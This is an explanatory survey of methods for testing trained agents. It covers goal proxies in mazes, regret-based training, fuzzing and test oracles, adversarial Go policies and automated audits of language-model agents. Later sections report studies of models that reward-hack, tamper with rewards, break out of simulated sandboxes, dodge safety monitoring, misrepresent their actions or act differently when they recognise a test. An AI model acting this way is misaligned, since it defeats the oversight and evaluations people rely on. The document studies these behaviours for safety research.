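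The remaining step is to fit S, τ and the starting value of the weights to the recorded choices. These are 57 numbers in total, and all 298 agents share them.

A simplified case shows why the order of goals can matter. Suppose all features learn at the same speed and don't affect each other, all weights start at 0, and training stops when the goal's value reaches 2. Training on a red cross then gives red and cross a value of 1 each. The table adds three histories with two training stages each.

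| Training history | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the agent first trains on a blue diamond, the second stage does not lower the values of blue and diamond. If it first trains on a red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 1 because it is red. The second stage then only has to add 1 more, split between red and cross, so cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage. Reversing the order of the stages matters only when the goals share a feature.

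The fitted model correctly predicted the more popular object in 87.7 per cent of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. The figure falls to 79.0 per cent without the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Removing those episodes can't change which object is more popular, so the lower figure must come from pairs that were previously left out as near-ties, probably because the agent seldom reached either object.

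Both percentages come from the data that Brown and Young used to fit the model, but its average error was hardly larger for training histories left out of the fitting. A model fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the choices of two-stage agents far better than chance. A version that used only the last training goal reached 77.3 per cent instead of 87.7, so the earlier stage clearly matters. A version without the order of the stages reached 87.1 per cent, so order adds little on average, though it may matter more for particular agents.

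The experiments used one type of network, one training algorithm, simple mazes and at most two stages. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which suits objects defined by a colour and a shape. A goal such as "finish the task without breaking anything" may not divide into features this way. The model could make predictions only after someone had chosen the ten features, trained agents and fitted the model to them.

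### One agent and its recipe

Suppose a tester puts an agent trained on red crosses in mazes with a red ring, which has the right colour, and a blue cross, which has the right shape. With Brown and Young's fitted values, the formulas predict that the agent will reach the cross first in about 58 per cent of episodes, the ring first in 9 per cent and neither in 33 per cent.

Suppose this agent actually reaches the cross in 80 of 100 episodes and the ring in the other 20. The model would have correctly predicted the direction of the agent's preference but not its size. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the agent's true rate of reaching the cross runs from about 71 to 87 per cent, so the agent clearly favours the cross in these mazes.

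Before attributing this to shape, the tester should check how many steps the agent takes, since reaching an object every time doesn't prove competence. Making the ring invisible would show how often the agent steps on it by accident. If that happens in about 20 per cent of episodes, as it did in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, then reaching the cross in 80 of 100 episodes may reflect a full preference for it.

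The two objects also differ in colour and shape, so the agent might be choosing blue or avoiding rings. Pairing a blue cross with a blue ring would test shape alone, while pairing it with a red cross would test colour alone.

Even with perfect controls, the results describe only this agent. More episodes would narrow the interval around its 80 per cent but would not show how an agent trained in the same way from another seed would behave. To learn about the training procedure, the tester has to train several agents and count each as one observation. If 7 of 10 agents favour the cross, the 95 per cent interval for the share of such agents runs from about 40 to 89 per cent, even though the tester has watched 1,000 episodes.

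Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history. They argue that having many similar histories partly makes up for this, which is reasonable for average results, such as shape's greater influence. But their account of what happens when red crosses follow blue diamonds is based on a single agent and might change with another seed.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

Once a test has revealed a proxy, developers can add levels to the training distribution in which the proxy fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way to do this without knowing the proxy in advance. It relies on *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets:

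regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is the level, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Suppose reaching the cheese earns 1 point, and a mouse has learnt to run to a corner instead of to the cheese. Its regret is 0 when the cheese is in that corner and 1 when the cheese is elsewhere. In a level where walls block the way to the cheese, the mouse also earns nothing, but its regret is 0 because no policy could do better. Choosing levels by low return would waste training on such impossible levels.

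In the ideal version of the method, an adversary picks the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and training minimises this worst case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the optimum for this objective falls short of the best possible return by at most ε on any later mix of levels. A policy that follows the proxy can't meet this condition if it falls short by more than ε in any level, because the adversary would choose that level. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, since rare levels hardly affect the average.

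Real adversaries are less thorough than an ideal one. Prioritised level replay, one of the methods tested, stores high-regret levels and trains the agent on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also randomly changes stored levels and keeps the changed versions that have high regret. The experiments compared both methods with ordinary training in three maze tasks and varied the share of training levels in which the proxy fails.

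When the proxy was the corner, ordinary training taught the agent the right goal only if about 10 per cent of levels placed the cheese away from the corner. Both regret-based methods succeeded with 1 per cent. In a second task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 per cent was enough even for ordinary training. No single percentage is therefore safe for every task, and the 2 per cent that helped so much in CoinRun may be too little elsewhere.

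The most successful combination was ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible return. It avoided the wrong goal in all three tasks, even when only 1 in 100,000 levels separated the goals. The exact calculation is possible in a small maze but not in most real tasks, where developers have to estimate the best return, for example from the highest return the agent has achieved in each level.

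That estimate failed in a version of the game with keys and chests. Chests are scarce in the levels that reveal the proxy, so agents seldom open many of them by chance. The highest return seen so far is then below the best possible return, which makes the level's regret look small. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

Developers still need to test agents trained in this way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured each agent's return in 256 levels that separated the two goals. For some agents, they also kept the walls and starting position fixed and tried 122 positions for the cheese. Mapping the results by cheese position can reveal that an agent finds the cheese only near the corner, which an average over all positions would not show.

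### Proxies that nobody listed

The main objection to testing in changed environments is that testers look only for proxies they already suspect. The red line and the yellow gem were meant to separate colour from shape, but many of the agents seem to have relied on a single colour channel, a proxy the testers had not considered.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Tests can leave the same ambiguity. Moving the coin separated it from the right-hand end of the level, but "run right" and "go to the wall" still led the agent to the same place until the researchers made the wall permeable. What looks like "run right" might also be a narrower goal, such as moving away from the starting point. Passing every test therefore rules out only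 the proxies that would have changed the agent's behaviour in at least one of them.

Testing many combinations reduces the problem but does not remove it. Brown and Young tried every pair of their 24 objects, but the objects differed only in colour and shape. An agent that always went to the nearer object would have chosen each one about half the time and would have seemed to have no preference.

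Results that don't fit any listed feature are therefore worth following up. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, neither colour nor shape explained why agents trained with the same recipe disagreed about the green line. Further investigation led to the colour channels, which explained only part of the disagreement, so other unlisted features may have played a part.

Regret-based training doesn't require anyone to name the proxy, but it can only use levels that its generator can produce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran ACCEL with no revealing levels in the original training set. It could still prevent the wrong goal if its random changes could move the cheese away from the corner. Otherwise, it had no revealing levels to find. Regret-based training also needs a reward that is correct in these unusual levels, and a developer who has never thought of them may not have checked it there.

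## Automated search for situations in which an agent fails

When testers can't think of a situation that would expose a fault, they can have a program try thousands. In *fuzzing*, a program runs software on randomly altered inputs and records which inputs make the software crash. When the software is a trained agent, the input is a starting situation, such as the positions of a car and the traffic around it, and the failure may be a simulated collision.

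A fuzzer needs a rule for choosing what to try next and a test oracle for deciding whether a run has failed. A better search rule finds more failures in the same time, but the search can report only the kinds of failure that the oracle detects.

### How MDPFuzz searches

*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) describes a fuzzer that uses only the sequence of situations in each run and the return, so it needs no access to the agent's network. MDP stands for Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of tasks in which an agent acts step by step.

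The fuzzer first spends two hours filling a pool with random starting situations. For each one it measures an *energy*, which is high if a small change to the start makes a large difference to the return:

E = |r − r′| / ‖Δ‖

Here r is the return from the original start, r′ is the return after a small random change, and ‖Δ‖ is the size of that change. The main search then repeats four steps for 12 hours:

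1. Pick a start from the pool, with a probability proportional to its energy. If three starts have energies of 1, 3 and 6, their chances are 10, 30 and 60 per cent.
2. Alter it slightly, for example by shifting the other vehicles.
3. Run the agent from the altered start for a fixed number of steps.
4. If the agent crashes, save the start as a failure. Otherwise, add it to the pool if the return was lower than before or the run was unfamiliar.

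Suppose a car earns 90 points from the original start and 70 from the altered one. The altered start joins the pool, and later changes can build on it, so the search gradually moves towards situations the agent handles badly.

To judge whether a run is unfamiliar, MDPFuzz estimates how densely earlier runs cover the same ground:

p = p(s₀) · Π p(s_t, s_t+1) / p(s_t)

Here s_t is the situation at step t, and the product runs over all steps. The fuzzer estimates the densities on the right from the runs so far, and a low p means the new run is unlike them. In an example from Pang and colleagues, a run has a density of 0.008, below the threshold of 0.01, so the fuzzer adds the run's start to the pool. After the fuzzer updates its estimates, the same run has a density of 0.048, so similar runs no longer count as new.

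MDPFuzz alters only the start of a run, because changing the scene halfway through could create a situation that the earlier ones would never have led to. Pang and colleagues tested five models, including two driving agents, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a walking robot, and found 598 crashes in total.

The unfamiliarity check turned out to be of little use. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in the original code. In one task, the pool stored the final situation of each run instead of its start, so the fuzzer altered situations in which the run was already over. They rewrote the program and compared it with a version without the unfamiliarity check and with purely random testing, using 5,000 tests per method on each of seven tasks. Both fuzzers beat random testing on six tasks, but the simpler version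 always found at least as many failures as the full one, and 175 per cent more in the aircraft task.

### Predictors, curiosity and variety

Some methods keep the basic loop but guide it with a second model, trained to predict failures from earlier runs labelled as passes or failures. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) describes two examples. STARLA summarises each run using the agent's estimates of how much reward its actions will bring, and a classifier uses the summary to estimate the probability of failure. The search then favours runs with a high probability. Indago uses a predictor to search for environment configurations in which the agent is likely to fail. Both need labelled runs before the search can start, and a well-trained agent rarely fails, so there are few failures to learn from.

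CureFuzz replaces MDPFuzz's density estimate with a measure of curiosity, which He and colleagues explain in detail. It uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output for every situation the agent meets. The novelty of a situation s is the remaining error:

novelty = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²

T is the fixed network, and P is the network that learns to predict T's output. Networks give similar outputs for similar inputs, so P also predicts well on situations close to those it was trained on. A large error therefore indicates that the search has reached a new kind of situation. This would not work if T gave every situation an unrelated random label, because then every untrained situation would look equally new.

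*Quality-diversity search* looks for failures that differ from each other. A common form divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best example found for each cell, which in testing means the run closest to failure. For a walking robot, each cell might combine a range of speeds with a range of body tilts. A slow forward fall then can't replace a fast backward fall, even if the search finds slow falls much more easily. However, the tester has to choose the features that define the cells, and if two failures differ only in other features, the search keeps at most one of them.

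### Three kinds of test oracle

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists three sources of oracles: explicit safety rules, comparisons between related tests, and comparisons between different policies.

A *crash oracle* uses a safety rule to decide whether a run has failed. In Pang and colleagues' walking task, for example, a run fails if the robot's head touches the ground. Pang and colleagues chose not to report every odd action, because agents often recover from one. When they forced a driving agent to steer fully left or right in 1 per cent of frames, none of 1,000 runs ended in a collision. Even when they did this in half of all frames, only 11.5 per cent of runs did.

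Some crashes are unavoidable, such as when a fuzzer puts a parked lorry one metre in front of a fast car. Pang and colleagues therefore count a crash as a bug only if an optimal policy could have completed the run safely. They keep alterations within each task's permitted range and use the simulator's own validity checks where these exist, but a permitted start could still be impossible to survive. Lin and colleagues checked that the hardest permitted starts in their own tasks could be solved.

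A *metamorphic oracle* compares the results of two related tests, so it works without the correct result of either. For example, a program that adds two numbers must give the same answer for (a, b) as for (b, a). *Gimitest* (2026) states the general rule that if two inputs x and y are related in a certain way, the results P(x) and P(y) must be related in a corresponding way.

One such relation is that an agent that succeeds in a hard situation should also succeed in an easier version of it. Suppose the coin-game agent clears a level with three pits but dies after a tester fills in the middle one. Its earlier moves would still have worked, since jumping over solid ground does no harm. The death was therefore avoidable, and the tester didn't need a perfect player to prove it. According to Lin and colleagues, Eniser and colleagues (2022) showed that agents can pass a hard task and fail an easier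 one. Delfosse and colleagues' simplified Atari games follow the same principle.

The proof depends on the second situation being easier, which was doubtful for two of those Atari variations. The relation is also only a minimum requirement, since an agent that dies in both levels satisfies it.

Metamorphic relations can also check an agent's predictions. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) tested an agent that plans in a two-lane strategy game by predicting how the game will develop after each possible move. Swapping the lanes in the input should also swap them in the prediction, but sometimes it did not. For language-model agents, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares the final state of the system. Two differently worded requests for the same meeting should both end with that meeting booked, whatever steps the agent takes.

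A *differential oracle* runs another policy from the same start as the agent under test. If that policy succeeds where the agent fails, the failure was avoidable. Kang, You and colleagues (2026) use this comparison in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* to screen out impossible situations. In their driving task, they count a crash only if a second driving agent, which fails in 2.5 per cent of random situations, completes the same route. However, this also discards every solvable situation in which both agents fail, so the test can't reveal a weakness that both acquired in training.

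### Starting with the hardest situations

Lin and colleagues studied agents that fail so rarely that even one failure is hard to find. In 100,000 random tests, their four agents each failed between 56 and 226 times. Such agents earn high rewards in almost every situation, so a search for low rewards has little information to guide it. In Cart Pole, the pole-balancing task, every successful run earns exactly 500 points, so MDPFuzz can't use the reward to distinguish a comfortable success from a narrow one.

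Priority Random Testing relies on a person to identify the hardest situations. For Cart Pole, these are starts with the cart far from the centre, the pole tilted and both already moving. The method tests these areas first and spreads its tests out by placing each new one far from all earlier ones. Suppose a starting value can range from 0 to 1, and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test will be at or near 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier value, and the one after that will be near 0.5.

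They compared the method with random testing, MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, a quality-diversity search and G-Model, which trains a diffusion model (a type of network used to generate images) to produce new test situations. The table gives the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Task | Priority Random Testing | Random testing | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
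| Cart Pole | 63 | 492 | 658 (G-Model) |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 533 | 567 (quality-diversity) |
| Mountain Car | 444 | 2,177 | 96 (MDPFuzz) |
| Humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 1,117 (CureFuzz) |

Random testing came second in the first two tasks, ahead of all four more elaborate methods. In Humanoid, Priority Random Testing's advantage over CureFuzz and quality-diversity search was not statistically significant.

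MDPFuzz did best in Mountain Car, where a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley, because rewards fall gradually around the situations in which the agent fails. Lin and colleagues had guessed that the failures would be at the bottom of the valley, but they were slightly to one side. MDPFuzz's count of 96 runs excludes the 2,000 successful runs that the researchers gave it to fill its pool. Including them brings the total to about 2,100, roughly the same as random testing.

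### Twelve hours for each fuzzer

Kang and colleagues gave five fuzzers and random testing 12 hours each on the same hardware, and repeated each experiment five times. They chose agents that rarely fail and used an updated version of MDPFuzz in response to the findings of Mazouni and colleagues. One of the fuzzers, SeqDivFuzz, stops a run early if it resembles previous runs. The table shows the average number of distinct crashes.

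| Method | Mountain Car | Walking robot | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks, largely because it needs no time for calculations. In Mountain Car, it completed about 627,000 tests, while CureFuzz completed 86,000. The driving simulator is slow, so every method completed only about 2,000 tests there, and choosing them carefully mattered more. But MDPFuzz's driving result varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of more than half its average.

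The counts also overstate how much a tester learns. Two crashes count as distinct if either the starting state or the path differs, so nearly identical crashes can add up to a large total. When Kang and colleagues grouped the driving crashes by behaviour, MDPFuzz's crashes fell into 2 groups on average, those from random testing into about 6, and G-Model's into about 10. Different fuzzers also rarely found crashes from the same starting states, which is a good reason to use more than one.

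### A challenger trained on the agent's own test runs

Some faults make an agent slow or wasteful without causing a crash. DELTA, a method by He and colleagues, searches for these faults with a differential oracle built from the agent's own test records. It first runs CureFuzz for two hours and saves every run. It then trains a second agent, the challenger, on these recordings alone, which is much quicker than training a new agent in the environment.

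In another two-hour search, both agents play from the same starts, and DELTA reports an "optimality bug" whenever the challenger earns a higher return. The search favours starts where the challenger has a large lead, the situations are new, or the two agents take different paths. Across five simulated control tasks, DELTA reported an average of 2,518 bugs per task. On average, it found 50.2 per cent more than the best of MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and G-Model in each task, with all of them using the same challenger as their oracle. He and colleagues did not include random testing in the comparison, so it is unclear how much of the advantage a simple baseline would have matched.

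The number of bugs also depends on DELTA's generous definition, which by default counts any lead by the challenger, however small. In Mountain Car, each step loses the agent 1 point, so DELTA reports a bug if the challenger reaches the hilltop even one step sooner than the agent being tested. It reported 3,752 bugs in that task, but grouping the agent's behaviour in these runs produced only three or four patterns. A tester can set a higher threshold, and where the environment is random, DELTA can run each agent five times and report only statistically significant differences.

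If the challenger never wins, He and colleagues take this as evidence that the original agent is close to optimal. This evidence is weak because the challenger learnt from the original agent's behaviour. If the original agent never turned back for a coin in any recorded run, the challenger has no example of turning back to learn from.

### Reusing saved failures

Starting states that caused failures can form a reusable test suite, which developers run again after every change to the agent. The mutation testing described earlier can measure how well such a suite detects planted faults. Testers can also reuse rules. In Lam and colleagues' strategy game, for example, a base can never regain health, so a tester can write this rule once and search all of an agent's predictions for violations. AI researchers who tried the system found previously unknown flaws in the agent, but the system works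 only for agents that plan with predictions people can read.

Repeating the search after a repair gives a fairer picture than rerunning only the saved tests, which can make the agent look better than it is. He and colleagues retrained their agents on the runs in which the challenger had done better. In Mountain Car, the original agent had an average of 167 recorded failures, and the retrained agent passed all of those tests, but a new search with CureFuzz found about 37 failures. The retrained walking agent failed about 6 of its 252 old tests, while a new search found 105 failures.

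Kang and colleagues found that retraining on one fuzzer's crashes can make an agent more vulnerable to another. After they retrained the walking robot on crashes from quality-diversity search, that method found 1,414 crashes, down from 2,418, but MDPFuzz found 11,702, up from 8,952. Only retraining on crashes from SeqDivFuzz reduced the count for every fuzzer, by between 2 and 79.5 per cent, although SeqDivFuzz had found by far the fewest crashes. A fuzzer that finds many crashes therefore does not necessarily produce a useful test suite.

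### Opponents that learn to win

A trained adversary acts throughout a run, whereas a fuzzer chooses only how the run starts. Testers hold the agent under test fixed and reward the adversary whenever that agent loses, so the adversary learns which actions make the agent fail.

The best-known results come from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that adversaries trained against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, won more than 97 per cent of games. The adversaries won by leading KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. This matters because a loss to a stronger player may be unavoidable. Most famously, they got KataGo to form a ring of stones that it then failed to protect. Human experts learnt to do the same without a computer's help.

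Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training on hand-made positions, training repeatedly against new adversaries, and using a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. As with the retrained walking robot, passing the old tests did not mean that the weakness was gone, since most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring.

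KataGo's blunders are capability failures, since nothing in them suggests that it was pursuing a goal other than winning. The final score also determines who wins, so the adversary's search had a suitable test for failure from the start.

### Agents that fail without crashing

Suppose a fuzzer with a crash oracle tests the CoinRun agent that learnt to run right. The fuzzer moves the pits, the enemies and the coin. The agent jumps over every obstacle, runs past the coin and waits safely at the end wall until time runs out. The fuzzer may add these starts to its pool, because missing the coin lowers the return from 10 to 0, but it reports no failures because its oracle detects only deaths.

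To find the fault, the tester has to include the intended goal in the oracle, for example by counting every run that ends without the coin as a failure. Some standard oracles already do this, such as the one for Mountain Car, where a run fails if the car doesn't reach its goal in time. The fuzzer must also be able to move the coin, since the agent will pass every test in which the coin stays at the end wall.

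A metamorphic oracle can help explain the failure. If the agent reaches a coin behind three pits but misses one on open ground near the start, lack of jumping skill can't be the reason. The agent may still have trouble recognising the coin in its new place, so the tester has to examine its path and run the competence checks described in the previous section.

Using the return as the oracle works in CoinRun because the reward there is correct. It would fail in the boat race, where an agent that circled the lagoon outscored human players. A challenger that finished the course would probably score less than the circling agent, so DELTA would report no bug. He and colleagues treat the reward as the reference for testing and its design as a separate problem, though a tester can add new requirements to the reward.

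MDPFuzz would be unsuitable for finding the boat's circling even if its oracle reported unfinished races, because circling brings high rewards and the search for low returns would lead away from it. Pang and colleagues say that users can define other undesired outcomes, as long as these bring reasonably low rewards. The tester would have to guide the search by a separate measure, such as the boat's distance from the finish line.

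## Behavioural audits of language-model agents

A fuzzer can generate thousands of starting situations for a driving agent because someone has listed what can vary, such as the positions of the other cars. Nobody can write such a list for a language-model agent, because its situation consists of the prompt, the files and tools it can use, and every reply it has received, sometimes over thousands of turns. Even a scenario with 20 details that can each take two values has more than a million versions.

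Testers can therefore try only a tiny sample of the possible situations, and may miss the ones that matter. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits did not reveal the misconduct behind four security incidents (discussed in a later section). The company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that seemed real in some ways and simulated in others, and that could not be solved within the permitted scope.

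The outcome is harder to judge too. A CoinRun agent either gets the coin or doesn't, but somebody has to read what a language-model agent did and decide whether it was misconduct. The agent may also recognise the test and behave differently than it would in real use.

### An audit with three models

Anthropic launched Petri, an open-source tool for automated audits, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri uses three language models. The *auditor* invents a scenario and plays everyone in it except the *target*, which is the model under test, and the *judge* scores the conversation.

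*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) used Petri to test whether a coding agent would cheat. An audit of this kind has five steps:

1. A person writes a short brief, which Petri calls a seed instruction (it has nothing to do with the random seed). Here the brief asks for a debugging task with a test that no honest solution can pass, and for a clear request not to modify the tests.
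2. The auditor writes the target's standing instructions, defines its tools and sends the first request as if it were a user.
3. When the target uses a tool, for example to open a file or run the tests, the auditor makes up the result. No code runs, so the target can't do any damage.
4. The conversation continues for up to 60 turns. The auditor can also return to an earlier point and try something else, which creates a new branch.
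5. The judge reads the transcript and scores it.

According to *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the current version, the judge can score 38 aspects of behaviour, such as unprompted flattery. It scores each from 1 to 10 and gives a written reason that cites particular messages, so a person can check the score against the transcript.

The choice of auditor and judge can affect the result. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 briefs with each of two auditor models, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judge models from different companies then scored every transcript. Reading the transcripts also revealed patterns behind the scores. Grok 4, for example, repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned.

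The scores are useful mainly for comparing models. A model's average score for deception depends on how many of the briefs give it a reason to deceive, and that number is largely arbitrary. The auditor also tries to provoke misconduct, so Anthropic expects higher rates than a fixed environment would produce.

Developers can check an audit method by planting faults in a model and seeing whether the audit finds them, much as mutation testing does for game agents. Anthropic has published AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours. The company also reports that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage it overtly. Models that misbehave only under particular conditions are harder to catch, and reward hacking may produce such models.

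### From reward hacking to other misconduct

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learnt reward hacking in the company's production environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*. If it is common, a flawed grader that teaches a model to cheat on one kind of task will often make it misbehave on others too.

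Outsiders could not check the result directly because they did not have Claude's weights or Anthropic's environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, and programming problems whose grader had three known exploits.

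A model may never discover an exploit by chance, so both teams told their models about the exploits. In one version of the experiment, the researchers described the exploits in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In the other, they first trained the model on invented news articles, research papers and blog posts that described the exploits. Golechha and colleagues generated about 70,000 such documents. In both versions, the researchers then trained the model on the exploitable problems with reinforcement learning.

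All four models learnt to hack when the prompt described the exploits. After training on the documents, both Olmo models learnt to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The models then took six misconduct tests adapted from the original study.

The most misaligned model trained on documents, a small Olmo, misbehaved in 12.8 per cent of cases on average. Most of this came from one test, Frame Colleague, where it misbehaved in 65 per cent of cases. Without that test, its average would have been 2.4 per cent. A second run that differed only in the seed reached 39 per cent on the same test. Golechha and colleagues describe the reward hacking as consistent and the emergent misalignment as inconsistent, although individual transcripts contained severe misconduct.

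Two of the researchers' controls showed increases in misconduct that reward hacking could not have caused. When they repeated the reinforcement learning with the exploits disabled, the small Olmo still drifted slightly towards misconduct. In two of the four models, training on the documents alone also increased misconduct, before any reinforcement learning. If the researchers had compared the trained models only with the originals, they would have attributed both effects to reward hacking.

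Golechha and colleagues also replaced the original judges with a single stricter one that checks for clearly harmful intent. The original judges worked well for Claude but sometimes counted gibberish or confusion from smaller models as misconduct.

Another team trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a more varied set of exploitable coding environments, without describing the exploits in advance. Both models learnt to hack and sometimes did so in unfamiliar environments. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its chain of thought. But both models scored close to zero on most of the misconduct tests from the original study, and their Petri scores barely changed. The exception was a test about disrupting a monitor. Kimi sometimes failed it, both before and after the training.

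### Hacker-Opus

In a larger experiment in August 2026, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 of its own reinforcement learning environments. Its researchers called the resulting model Hacker-Opus. They chose environments that a model had already exploited in a real training run or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. The experiment therefore imitates what might happen if a developer did little to filter out such environments.

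The researchers tested Hacker-Opus in simulated cybersecurity exercises, where another language model invented the results of every tool call. Hacker-Opus broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to Anthropic and others. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. The main control, the same model before the reward-hacking training, carried out no unauthorised attacks in the cybersecurity simulations.

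Hacker-Opus misbehaved when it could see a grader or when misconduct could earn a high score, and its chain of thought showed a strong motivation to satisfy the grader. It appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader or where misconduct could not earn a high score. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the current episode. They considered its misalignment very hard to recognise from normal behavioural evaluations.

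An average over many scenarios can hide misbehaviour that occurs in only a few of them. Suppose 5 of 181 scenarios contain a visible grader, and a model misbehaves in 38 per cent of its runs there and never elsewhere. Its overall rate is about 1 per cent, which a developer might dismiss as noise from the judge. Auditors can check for this by writing two versions of each scenario, one with a visible grader and one without, and comparing the results.

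In a later simulation, Anthropic recreated a simplified version of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The task had no honest solution, and the steps of the attack were deliberately easy, so the test measured willingness rather than skill. The model trained to hack rewards carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs. Eight other models, including the ordinary version of Claude Opus 4.8, never did.

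The error bar on the 38 per cent runs from about 26 to 52 per cent, which is consistent with roughly 50 runs. If the other models also had about 50 runs each, one with a true attack rate of 6 per cent would still have a 5 per cent chance of showing no attacks. The difference between Hacker-Opus and the others is therefore clear, but the zeros don't prove that the others would never attack.

Comparing Hacker-Opus with its starting checkpoint rules out causes in the model's earlier training, but doesn't by itself separate the effect of reward hacking from that of additional reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues saw drift with the exploits disabled, which is a reason to add a third model, trained for just as long in repaired versions of the same environments.

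### Why the studies disagree

| Experiment | Models | Where they learnt to hack | Misconduct beyond reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | Anthropic's production environments, with exploits described in advance | Consistent across tests |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Programming problems with three exploits, described in advance | Inconsistent and mostly in two tests |
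| Kimi and GPT-OSS experiment | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B | Varied coding environments, with no description | Almost none |
| Hacker-Opus | A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 | 80 exploitable production environments | Severe, where it could raise the score |

No two of these experiments differ in only one respect, so they can't isolate a single cause. The choice of model probably matters, but Kimi and GPT-OSS can also develop emergent misalignment. Both became broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them directly on examples of bad behaviour instead of using rewards.

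Describing the exploits in advance may also make a difference. If a model has read about reward hacking as a single kind of misbehaviour, learning to do it might lead the model to adopt other behaviour it associates with reward hacking, whereas a model that discovers many separate tricks may learn only those tricks. This would fit the results for Kimi and GPT-OSS, but nobody has tested it by changing only the descriptions.

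Golechha and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point, may matter too. They compared two runs, and the model with the higher penalty more often hacked without mentioning it in its chain of thought. They suspect that such a model has partly memorised the hack, and that this might affect its other behaviour less. They present this as a hypothesis because they didn't repeat the comparison with more seeds.

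Differences in testing may explain much of the disagreement. A team that gave Hacker-Opus only ordinary tests might have reported that it hacks rewards but is otherwise aligned, which is close to what the Kimi and GPT-OSS team concluded. That team's models also sought rewards mainly in tasks that resembled their training or had an obvious scoring rule. Testing those models in Anthropic's attack simulation would help show whether they lack the wider misconduct or the team's tests missed it.

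### Models that recognise a test

Models can become more likely during training to recognise that they are being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. In an experimental run by Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported in September 2025, it rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The two organisations later studied training meant to improve capabilities in o3 and newer OpenAI models. The models increasingly reasoned about how someone might reward, grade or oversee their work, in games and capability tests as well as alignment tests. The researchers call this "metagaming" and consider it useful for many kinds of task, so it may emerge even if developers don't train for it.

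The usual measure of evaluation awareness is how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. This gives only a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model's frequent mentions of being tested made the results unreliable.

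Models that recognise a test do not always behave better. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a model often identified an alignment test correctly, reasoned at length, and then chose the misaligned action.

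Golechha and colleagues found some evidence that recognising an evaluation does affect a model's behaviour. They added sentences to the prompt of an Olmo model that had learnt to hack. Telling it that it was in an evaluation reduced misconduct more than asking it to behave well. They are not confident in the effect because the differences were small and the experiment covered only two models.

Treating a situation as fake can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulations of its own security incidents, models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they treated something about the situation as fake. The result is hard to interpret because the situations were in fact simulated. An audit can therefore underestimate or overestimate misconduct, depending on what the model treats as acceptable in a test.

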